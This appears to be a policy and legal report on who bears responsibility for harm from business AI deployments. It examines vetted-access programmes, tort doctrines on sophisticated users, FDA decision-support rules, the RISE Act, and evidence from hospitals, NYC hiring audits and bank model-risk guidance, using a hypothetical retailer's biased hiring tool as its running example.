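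Anthropic's policy allows security testing with the owner's permission, but its automatic safeguards may still block some of that work. A block does not in itself mean that the user has broken a rule. Customers whose legitimate work is blocked can apply to the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program. The general policy does not give the eligibility criteria for either program.

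Approval loosens the filters but leaves the prohibitions in place. A verified security firm still may not attack a system without its owner's permission, and a verified laboratory may not modify a pathogen to make it spread more easily. Verification in either programme would also not help the retailer with its hiring tool, because the rules on human review and disclosure are separate from those filters.

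In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. A retailer that builds on Fable gets the same safeguards as a student who uses it at home, and a company does not automatically get access to Mythos by being large or spending more.

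OpenAI introduced a comparable programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. An independent researcher could qualify without an employer, which suggests that the programme was not meant to reward business customers.

Being a business is weak evidence of good intentions, because almost anyone can register a company, including criminals who want access to a model. Nor does it show that a customer needs a blocked capability. An honest retailer, for example, doesn't need help breaking into servers. Checking a customer's identity gives the developer someone to hold responsible if things go wrong, and checking its purpose shows whether it needs the capability. Both checks are more informative than a business account, but they take time and money, which may put off small security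 firms and university laboratories.

Microsoft once vetted business customers and also required them to take precautions. An older version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* limited the service to enterprise customers and partners that had registered and that Microsoft had approved. Approved customers still had to provide meaningful human oversight where appropriate.

Vetting can become outdated, because a customer's staff, ownership or projects may change after the developer checks it. Criminals have already misused credentials stolen from business customers, and a verified account would be more valuable to them because its filters are looser. Approved customers therefore need at least as much monitoring as ordinary ones, even though their legitimate work will produce more false alarms.

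### Tailored terms for governments

Anthropic's policy allows a different kind of exception for some government customers. Anthropic can sign contracts with them that adapt its restrictions to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges that the contract and the safeguards are adequate to limit the harm. The same clause was in the policy by June 2024 and has remained through later revisions.

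This goes further than vetted access because it can change what the customer is allowed to do as well as what the model will block. One argument for it is that a public agency may have lawful powers that a company lacks, and a general policy cannot anticipate all of them. But those powers can do great harm to people who have no say in the contract. For example, Anthropic's ordinary rules prohibit using Claude to suggest whom the police should arrest, and readers of the published policy cannot tell whether a particular agency has negotiated an exception.

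OpenAI has published principles for its national security and law enforcement work, which rule out supporting mass domestic surveillance and call for appropriate human judgement where the consequences are serious. Outsiders can use published limits like these to hold the company to account, even when the contracts are secret.

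## What does the sophisticated-user doctrine excuse, and does it fit AI?

Long before modern AI, US courts accepted the sophisticated-user doctrine. Under this rule of tort law (the law on compensating people for harm), a supplier need not warn a user about a danger that the user knows about or should know about. The sophisticated-intermediary doctrine determines when a supplier may rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn people further down the supply chain.

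Both rules draw on section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of US case law that many courts follow. Section 388 makes a supplier liable for physical harm if it knows or should know that a product is likely to be dangerous, has no reason to believe that users will realise this, and fails to take reasonable care to inform them. Two official comments apply this rule to expert customers. Under comment k, a supplier that has reason to expect specialists to use its product need not warn about a danger that only specialists would notice. When a warning passes through someone else, the test under comment n is whether the supplier has reasonable assurance that the information will reach the people whose safety depends on it.

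### A trained technician and a toxic gas

William Keith Johnson repaired air-conditioning systems. He had completed a year-long course and held the US Environmental Protection Agency's highest certification for work with refrigerants. In 2002 he worked on a system containing R-22, a refrigerant that can break down into the toxic gas phosgene when a technician heats the pipes to join them. Johnson developed pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. He blamed phosgene from his repair work and sued American Standard, which had made part of the system in 1965, for failing to warn him.

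In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court ruled for the company, though it accepted that some trained technicians might not know the danger of heating the refrigerant R-22. Johnson received a safety sheet whenever he bought R-22, but said he had not understood from it that he should avoid heating the refrigerant. The court asked whether people in his trade knew or should have known of this particular risk. Technicians had generally known of it since as early as 1931, and even Johnson's expert witness agreed that they should have known.

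The court gave two main reasons for considering what the trade generally knows instead of what the individual technician knew. A manufacturer cannot find out which technicians misread the manual or forgot their training, and anyone who works as a trained technician implies that he has a technician's knowledge. The court also worried that warning people about things they already know would teach them to ignore warnings.

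The California Supreme Court considered what the trade knew at the time of the injury, not when American Standard made the equipment. The timing made no difference in Johnson's case, because technicians knew about phosgene in both 1965 and 2002. It could matter a great deal with a newer technology, because a supplier that kept quiet about a little-known fault could escape liability for injuries that happened after the trade discovered it.

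### An asbestos supplier and a warehouse worker

Johnson was both the expert and the person who got hurt, but William Webb was not an expert. He worked for a pipe distributor from 1969 to 1979, handling asbestos cement pipe that left a dusty residue. The pipe had no warning label, and nobody told him the dust could cause cancer. In 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos.

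The pipe came from Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products. During the 1970s, a company called Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville. Johns-Manville had its own asbestos mine and research department and had known about the health hazards since the 1930s. Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn such a knowledgeable buyer. A jury held Special Electric 18% responsible for Webb's illness, Johns-Manville 49%, and other companies the rest. The trial judge then overturned the verdict against Special Electric.

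In the California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), the judges ruled that the verdict should have stood. They set a test with two parts, both of which the supplier must prove:

1. The supplier gave the buyer adequate warnings, or knew that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger.
2. The supplier actually relied on the buyer to warn people downstream, and it was reasonable to do so.

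Whether reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could effectively warn people itself. In an earlier California case, a ski-binding manufacturer had told a rental shop that its bindings did not work safely with certain untreated boots, and had explained how to recognise and treat them. The manufacturer had no effective way to reach individual skiers, and the shop had its own legal duty to protect them, so the manufacturer could rely on the shop.

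Special Electric had a much weaker case. Johns-Manville clearly knew about the dangers of asbestos in general, but no evidence established that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was. At least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville had failed to warn even its own workers before the mid-1970s.

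Two of the seven judges wanted a stricter rule. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye argued that a supplier should have to warn its buyer unless it knows the buyer is actually aware of the danger. She reasoned that warning a direct customer is only a small burden because the supplier can put the warning in the contract or on the packaging. Business groups had argued instead that the duty to warn should rest with whoever is in the "best position" to do it effectively, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a joint brief with them.

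Prescription drugs have a related rule, the learned-intermediary doctrine. A manufacturer can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who decides whether the drug suits the patient and explains the risks. The rule makes sense because the doctor examines the patient, controls access to the drug and has a professional duty to act in the patient's interests.

| Doctrine | Who gets hurt | Whose knowledge matters | What the supplier still has to do |
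|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated user | The expert user | The user's trade or profession | Warn about dangers the trade would not know |
| Sophisticated intermediary | Someone downstream of the buyer | The buyer | Warn the buyer if necessary, and have good reason to rely on it to warn others |
| Learned intermediary | The patient | The doctor | Give the doctor adequate warnings |

### What the doctrines leave in place

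These doctrines are mainly a defence against claims that a supplier failed to warn, and they generally do not excuse a dangerous design. Johnson also sued Honeywell, and according to FindLaw's *Johnson v. Honeywell Int'l Inc., No. B210799* (2009), a California appeal court applied the sophisticated-user defence to his negligence claim but not to his strict-liability claim. The surviving claim concerned design, and the test was whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

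The distinction matters for AI because many complaints about AI systems are about how they behave. Suppose the retailer's hiring tool gives low ratings to people who took time off to care for a relative. If the vendor tells the retailer about this, the retailer can correct for it, but the tool will keep giving those applicants low ratings until someone fixes it. The retailer's expertise would be a poor excuse for the vendor's failure to fix it.

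States also disagree about which claims the defence covers. California allows it against strict-liability claims for failure to warn, but federal courts in Michigan and New Jersey have refused to apply it outside negligence. A supplier that sells nationwide therefore cannot assume that selling to expert customers reduces its duties in every state.

### The hiring tool

The doctrines fit the hiring tool only by analogy, because section 388 deals with physical harm and a rejected applicant misses out on a job. Her claim is more likely to rest on discrimination law. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that courts extend negligence law to some economic and emotional injuries from general-purpose models, when the model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Even without that change, lawmakers could borrow the doctrines' reasoning when deciding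 what to require of AI suppliers.

#### Does the trade know about the danger?

Most recruiters have probably heard that AI can be biased, but that is general knowledge, like Johns-Manville's knowledge of asbestos. The retailer needs to know whether this version of the tool, with this job description, underrates particular groups of applicants. The racial gap in OpenAI models' hiring recommendations changed direction between 2023 and 2024, so a retailer that had carefully studied the earlier model would have been wrong about the later one.

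Johnson's certificate showed that he had studied how refrigerants break down. Recruiters do not need a comparable qualification to use a rating tool, so a court would find it harder to say what all of them should know. How much business buyers actually know probably varies widely.

#### Does the supplier know more than the buyer?

In *Johnson*, the court discussed an earlier case about a truck that caught fire after a crash. The buyer had received the truck unfinished and added a refrigeration unit. The manufacturer did not have to warn the buyer that petrol is flammable, partly because nothing suggested that the manufacturer knew of any feature the buyer did not know about or could not readily see.

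The retailer cannot inspect its hiring tool in this way, because it does not normally see the vendor's prompt or how the developer trained the model. It could run its own tests, but with few applicants they might miss a modest difference between groups. Cantil-Sakauye's argument about cost is persuasive here, because the vendor can send every customer the same test results for almost nothing.

English law may support a similar conclusion on different grounds. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the views of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts, using the example of a radiologist who reviews scans with an AI tool. Despite the radiologist's expertise, the tool's developer may owe a duty of care if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect, and would cause harm.

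#### What happens when the model changes?

R-22 breaks down in the same way today as it did in 1931, but a vendor can replace the model behind its hiring tool overnight. The retailer's past experience and tests may be a poor guide to how the new version behaves. If the vendor does not announce the change, the retailer may not know to test again.

California's timing rule would make this a serious problem for the vendor. If an applicant receives an unfairly low rating on the first day of a new version, a court would look at what recruiters should have known that day, and they could hardly have known about a fault in a version they had never heard of. The vendor could largely solve this by announcing updates in advance, listing the changes and letting the retailer keep the old version while it tests the new one. The UKJT also thinks a company may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care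 if it has previously sent out updates to address risks.

#### Can anyone usefully warn the applicant?

The retailer can easily tell applicants about the tool in the job advertisement, and a vendor that runs the online application form can tell them there. An asbestos supplier, by contrast, usually has no contact with the people who handle the finished product. ADP's opt-out shows that a vendor can also give applicants a choice.

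The harder problem is that the applicant can do little with the warning. A technician who knows about phosgene can wear a respirator, and a skier can ask for different boots. An applicant who learns that an AI tool may misjudge her can opt out, if the retailer allows it, or look for work elsewhere. Neither choice makes the rating more accurate, and she could lose the job either way. A notice would help her more if it explained how to correct an error or ask a person to review her application.

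The vendor also needs a good reason to rely on the retailer. In *Webb*, the court noted that a buyer may hold back a warning that would make its own product less attractive, and a retailer might worry that a notice would discourage good candidates or invite complaints. A law requiring the retailer to notify applicants would make reliance more reasonable, unless the vendor knew that the retailer was ignoring it. The vendor would also have to show that it actually relied on the retailer. A contract assigning the retailer the task of notifying applicants would be useful evidence. Anthropic's usage policy would not be enough, since it does not specify which company must notify them.

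### Is a model just a component?

The component-parts doctrine, which the California Supreme Court also explained in *Webb*, might be a better defence for the developer of the underlying model. Under this doctrine, the maker of a component is generally not liable for injuries from the finished product unless the component itself was defective and caused the injury, or the maker took part in integrating it in a way that made the product defective. The doctrine limits liability because component makers cannot be expected to follow every product their customers build.

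California courts have applied a version of this doctrine to raw materials. In a case about silicone breast implants, an appeals court ruled that the silicone supplier owed no duty to the patients because the material was not inherently dangerous, the buyer was sophisticated, the manufacturer substantially changed the material, and the supplier had only a limited role in making the implants.

A developer could argue that its model is similar. The developer sells a general-purpose system to a specialist software vendor, which writes the prompt, designs the rating scale and sells the result to retailers. This is a reasonable defence if the vendor causes the problem, for example by telling the model to penalise gaps in employment. The UKJT likewise thinks that the developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build) is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm it could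 not foresee.

But the comparison weakens if the bias comes from the model itself, since the model would then arguably be a defective component. Developers also stay more involved than a silicone supplier does. A developer that provides its model through an API runs it on every résumé, decides when to replace it and sets rules for its use. Bias in hiring is also foreseeable, since developers' own policies list employment as a sensitive use.

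If courts accepted every company's excuse, the applicant could be left with nobody to sue. The developer would point to the vendor's product, the vendor to the retailer's expertise, and the retailer to a fault it could not have detected. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* already finds that very few legal options exist when AI companies create unsafe products. Applying the sophisticated-user defence to AI without its conditions would make that problem worse.

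### Where the doctrine fits well

The best case for applying the doctrine to AI is a large bank whose own model-validation staff test models before the bank relies on them. Suppose the bank buys a model to forecast how much cash its branches will need. Its staff compare the forecasts with several years of records, find out when the model performs badly, and repeat the tests before accepting an update. They may soon know more than the developer about how well the model works for this purpose.

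These people would learn nothing from a general warning that AI can make mistakes. They would benefit more from technical information they cannot get themselves, such as what data the developer used and what changed in the latest version. If a forecast is wrong, the bank loses the money or has to deal with an empty cash machine, so it would be reasonable to let the bank and its supplier decide how much explanation the bank needs.

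The doctrine would fit less well if the bank used the model to decide who gets a loan. The validation staff might be just as skilled, but they would protect borrowers only if the bank asked them to look for unfair refusals as well as bad debts. In a passage that *Webb* quotes, a California appeal court said there must be reason to believe that the buyer's sophistication is "likely to operate to protect the user". A regulator that checks for unfair lending could provide such a reason, but the size of the bank's technical team does not.

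Even for the cash forecasts, the doctrine would reduce only the need for warnings and explanations. The developer would still have model-level duties, such as securing the weights, because those duties protect people outside the bank.

### Medical software that a professional can check

US medical-device law contains a more demanding version of the same idea. In 2016 Congress changed the definition of a medical device to exclude some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exclusion in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the resulting division between "device" software, which the FDA regulates, and "non-device" software, which is exempt.

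Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exemption:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a test result, a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

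The fourth criterion resembles the sophisticated-user doctrine but requires more of the supplier. Besides her training, a doctor needs the information to check a particular recommendation. The FDA recommends that the supplier explain in plain language how it developed and tested the software, what data it used and how well the software performed in clinical studies. The doctor should be able to judge whether those data represent her patients. The software should also show her relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing information. The FDA expects adequate background information even if the software is complex or proprietary.

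The doctor must also have time to use all this. The FDA says software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because people under time pressure are more likely to accept what an automated system suggests, a tendency known as automation bias. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by Covington, another law firm, points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

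The 2026 guidance is more lenient with software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. This would normally fail the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other requirements. Its examples show how a small change can bring a product back under FDA oversight:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA continues to oversee the software |
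|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's future risk of heart problems | Predicting the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Recommending a course of care for chronic low back pain | Doing the same for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarising a radiologist's findings and suggesting a diagnosis | Also analysing the image to produce the findings |

Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers remains a medical device. The law treats a similar tool for professionals more lightly because a qualified person can check the advice, so a hospital could not obtain the exemption for a patient chatbot simply by buying it.

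A similar test would be useful for the hiring tool. A tool that only labeled an applicant "low match" would fail, because the recruiter could not tell why. A tool that linked each score to the job requirements and the relevant lines of the résumé, and showed what it could not find, would come closer to passing. The recruiter would still need time to read the explanation. Hiring is rarely urgent in the way medical care can be, but a recruiter with 600 applications and one afternoon is under much the same pressure to accept the tool's answer.

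The recruiter must also be free to disagree with the ranking. If her manager questions every departure from it, she has little real opportunity to review it independently. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of bills in Congress, includes a proposal called the Right to Override Act. It would give health professionals protections, including whistleblower protections, when they use their own judgement to override an AI system.

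### The RISE Act

In June 2025 U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a much broader protection for AI developers. Her *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* would make them immune from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional" uses their product to serve a client. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), her office said that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers would keep their legal duty to check the system's outputs and stand behind their advice.

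To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to:

- publish a model card, which describes the training data sources, test methods, performance, intended uses and limitations;
- publish the model specification, including the system prompt, any guiding document used in training and the instructions given to human raters;
- give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, ways the product can fail and appropriate uses;
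- update these documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material way in which the product can fail.

The developer could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. The bill would not protect the developer from claims of recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

To be protected under the RISE Act, developers would have to disclose more than the sophisticated-user doctrine requires, but the bill would also excuse much more. The doctrine protects a supplier that did not warn customers about a danger they should have known about. The bill would protect a developer from liability for the product's errors, including false information and failure to do something the product is advertised to do. Suppose an AI tool misses a dangerous interaction between two drugs and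 a patient is harmed. If the developer met the bill's conditions, the patient could sue only the doctor or another party. If the doctor had taken reasonable care, the patient might receive nothing.

The retailer's hiring tool would not qualify. A learned professional must hold a licence or other official authorisation and owe clients a duty of care, and recruiters generally do not meet both requirements. The applicant is not a client either, since she has not hired the recruiter or relied on their advice. As with the FDA exemption, whether the bill applies depends on who uses the system and for whom, so a business account would not be enough.

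The 30-day deadline addresses the risk that a professional's knowledge can become outdated when a model changes. But a developer loses its immunity only if its failure to update the documents causes harm after the deadline. A doctor could apparently use a new version with the old documentation for up to 30 days while the developer remained immune. Requiring developers to update the documents before the new version goes live would close this gap.

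Another problem with making duties depend on what the developer discovers is that, as Ramakrishnan warns, the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He therefore wants the government or independent experts to make sure they investigate. The RISE Act would reduce this problem by rewarding disclosure with immunity. But a developer that avoided looking for a new kind of failure would have nothing to add to its documents, and could remain immune as long as its conduct was not reckless.

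The bill was meant to take effect in December 2025, but as of 3 August 2026 Steptoe still listed it as only introduced. Steptoe listed the AI LEAD Act the same way. That bill would take nearly the opposite approach, letting people sue both developers and deployers for harm that their AI systems cause to businesses or consumers.

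## Do business buyers know enough to manage the risk?

The sophisticated-user doctrine concerns what a buyer should know about a product. Studies of buyers can help answer the more practical question of how many of them check what they buy. Hospitals are a good place to start because they employ clinicians and statisticians, answer to regulators, and know that a faulty tool could kill someone.

### How hospitals check predictive models

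Hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, a patient's chance of being readmitted within a month. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Health Affairs, January 2025), Paige Nong and four colleagues analyzed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of the hospitals reported using predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, MedTech Dive reported.

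Local checks matter because a model that works well on one hospital's patients may work badly on another's. Hospitals that had built their own tools were more likely to report such checks than those using a tool from their health-records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals with higher profit margins were also more likely to report them. The hospitals most dependent on a vendor are therefore the least likely to check its product. This may be because a hospital that can build a model also has the staff to test it, rather than because buying a product makes a hospital careless.

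In the 2024 round of the survey, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias, both higher than a year earlier. Another 21% did not know whether their hospital had checked for bias. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a check could be anything from a proper study to a look at the vendor's dashboard.

### The Epic sepsis model

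Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

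With alerts set to trigger at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

Epic may have run its own tests correctly. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers as saying that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. To understand Epic's figures, a hospital would have had to ask how Epic decided who had sepsis.

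Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the new version adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis that Epic said had not existed when it developed the first model. Hospitals could also tune the new version on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

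Even with the better model, the buyer needs to be skilled. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases. Staff at the four systems would also have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the original. Some may have had good reason. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the original's AUC has ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in different outside tests. A hospital would have to test the model to know where in that range it fell.

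The case supports both sides of the argument about expert buyers. Michigan, a customer, found the problem without seeing inside the model, published the result, and got a better product the following year, though Epic may have had other reasons to rebuild it. But Michigan is a research university, and hundreds of other hospitals had bought the same model.

### New York City's hiring audits

If the retailer used its hiring tool in New York City, it might be subject to the city's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group.

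Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search employers' websites and job listings for audit reports and notices to applicants, as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

The other 380 did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such tool, or may have sent the notice by email. Others may have decided that their tool falls outside the law, which applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two retailers could therefore use the same tool and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell a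 breach from an exemption.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said New York City's law on AI hiring tools did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers that had stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

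The published audits probably give too favourable a picture. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators may start to suspect discrimination. In interviews for a related study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Withholding a bad audit may be rational for an employer, since the city's fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation and the audit could help an applicant win a much larger discrimination claim.

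New York City did little to check who was complying with its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommended changes.

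The law also requires an audit that many employers cannot provide. Most lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. Some employers posted their vendor's audit instead, but DLA Piper warns them not to assume that such an audit meets the legal requirements.

### Can companies list, test and stop their AI agents?

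A company cannot manage an agent that it does not know it has. Government departments have struggled to list even their ordinary AI systems. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a US Government Accountability Office review which found that only five of 20 federal agencies' AI inventories had comprehensive data on each use.

Most figures on agents come from companies with something to sell, so they deserve some suspicion. In research released by Cequence, a security vendor, the research firm EMA found that 53% of organisations had an automated central inventory of their agents and 47% could not reliably list them all, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. EMA also found that companies had paused or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots, often without fully cleaning up agents that had credentials for live systems. An intruder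 could use any of those credentials that still work.

Evidence on testing is less clear. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Of those surveyed, 56% let agents make some changes to live systems on the strength of automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Companies rarely change policy that fast, so some of the drop may be due to who answered. Automated tests may also be enough for a small change to a website.

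The consultancy Deloitte found in its 2026 survey that about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone and records of what it did. Deloitte sells advice on this, and "mature" is a demanding standard, so a company could fall short of it and still have sensible controls.

Companies may struggle to switch off an AI agent quickly. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security workers, asked people in the field how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident. According to Intelligibberish's *56% of Security Teams Can't Tell You* (2026), 56% did not know, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Salt Security, which sells security software, asked a narrower question and found that only 17.5% could interrupt agents automatically, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents,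 survey says*. A company without an automatic cut-off may still have an employee who can revoke the agent's password.

The employee responsible for stopping an AI system needs to know that it is her job. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, argued that a bank needs a rehearsed plan for who can stop the system, when, and what replaces it. He said a kill switch isn't a control unless it has been tested in production.

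Some buyers act when things go wrong. Sinch, a company that sells communications software, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers and found that 74% of enterprises had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent, according to University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. The figure was 81% among those with the most mature governance, which may be better at noticing faults or may run more agents. But they found the problems after customers had started using the agents.

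### Banks and other large buyers

Banks are the best evidence for the premise that business buyers are experts. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance (SR 11-7) telling banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people who did not build a model validate it, and apply the same principles to models they bought. Many large banks therefore have staff whose job is to look for faults in other people's models. The guidance was not a law, but a bank that ignored it could expect trouble from its supervisors.

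In April 2026 US regulators replaced their earlier guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. KPMG (2026) reports that supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they may if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

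The biggest gap is that the new guidance excludes generative AI and agents, though it applies to conventional AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains. The regulators' stated reason, quoted in American Banker, is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical model for predicting loan defaults but not a hiring tool built on a language model. This may change, since the regulators plan to ask for information about generative AI and agents.

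A sensible bank will have its validation staff apply their existing skills to the new systems, but models that are new and change quickly are harder to validate. It would be odd to treat banks' experience with older models as proof that they can manage these ones when their own regulators have held back.

Large financial firms also depend on outside suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were using AI and that third parties supplied about a third of the uses. A bank can test how such a system handles the bank's own data, but it has to ask the supplier how the system was made.

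Big customers have real bargaining power. Their objections to Anthropic's data-retention rule led the company to offer an alternative, though they were protecting their own data. The Michigan researchers' work on sepsis is a better example of a buyer improving a product for the people it affects, but hospitals have a professional duty to patients that most employers do not have to job applicants.

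### Small businesses on standard terms

A family firm with three shops could buy the same hiring tool as the national retailer. It would probably accept the vendor's standard terms online, and nobody on its staff would know how to test a model. Salesforce's point about negotiated contracts does not apply to such a buyer, which is much more like a consumer in this respect.

Hiring a data scientist for a week would not solve the problem, because the firm has too few applicants for a reliable test. Suppose the tool recommends 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, an impact ratio of 0.8. The firm would need nearly 400 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with a standard statistical test. Getting that many might take years, and the vendor could change the model several times before then.

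Even many large employers have too few applicants to detect smaller gaps. Detecting a gap of about two percentage points, like the one between men and women in ADP's résumé test, would take about 4,700 applicants of each sex. The vendor is better able to detect such gaps, however skilled its customers are, because it can combine data from many of them.

Small firms do have some advantages. An owner who gets 20 applications can read them all, and she knows what the job involves. She may be less likely than a busy recruiter to let a hiring tool decide. If she does rely on it, she can harm only a few people, but a vendor with thousands of such customers could repeat the same error at every one of them.

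Most of the surveys about agents covered large organisations, so they provide little evidence about firms like hers. The hospital results suggest that firms with less money will check less. A rule that presumes anyone with a business account has expertise would therefore most overestimate the customers who are least able to correct for the mistake.

### What a buyer cannot find out alone

Some of the knowledge that a buyer needs comes from its own records, and a careful buyer has no excuse for lacking it. The rest is with the vendor or the developer. For the retailer's hiring tool, the division looks roughly like this:

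| Question | Can the retailer find out alone? | Who can answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| How often do recruiters overrule the rating? | Yes | The retailer |
| Who can change the tool's settings? | Mostly | The retailer and the vendor |
| Do selection rates differ between groups? | Only with enough applicants | The vendor, using many customers' data |
| Has the model or the vendor's prompt changed? | Only if the ratings visibly shift | The vendor and the developer |
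| What data did the model learn from? | No | The developer |
| What faults did earlier tests reveal? | No | The vendor and the developer |
| Have other customers reported the same fault? | No | The vendor |

A buyer does not need all of this to judge whether a tool works. The Michigan researchers had only the model's scores and the patients' records, but they could see which patients developed sepsis. The retailer has no record of outcomes for the applicants it rejects, so it depends more on the vendor's tests.

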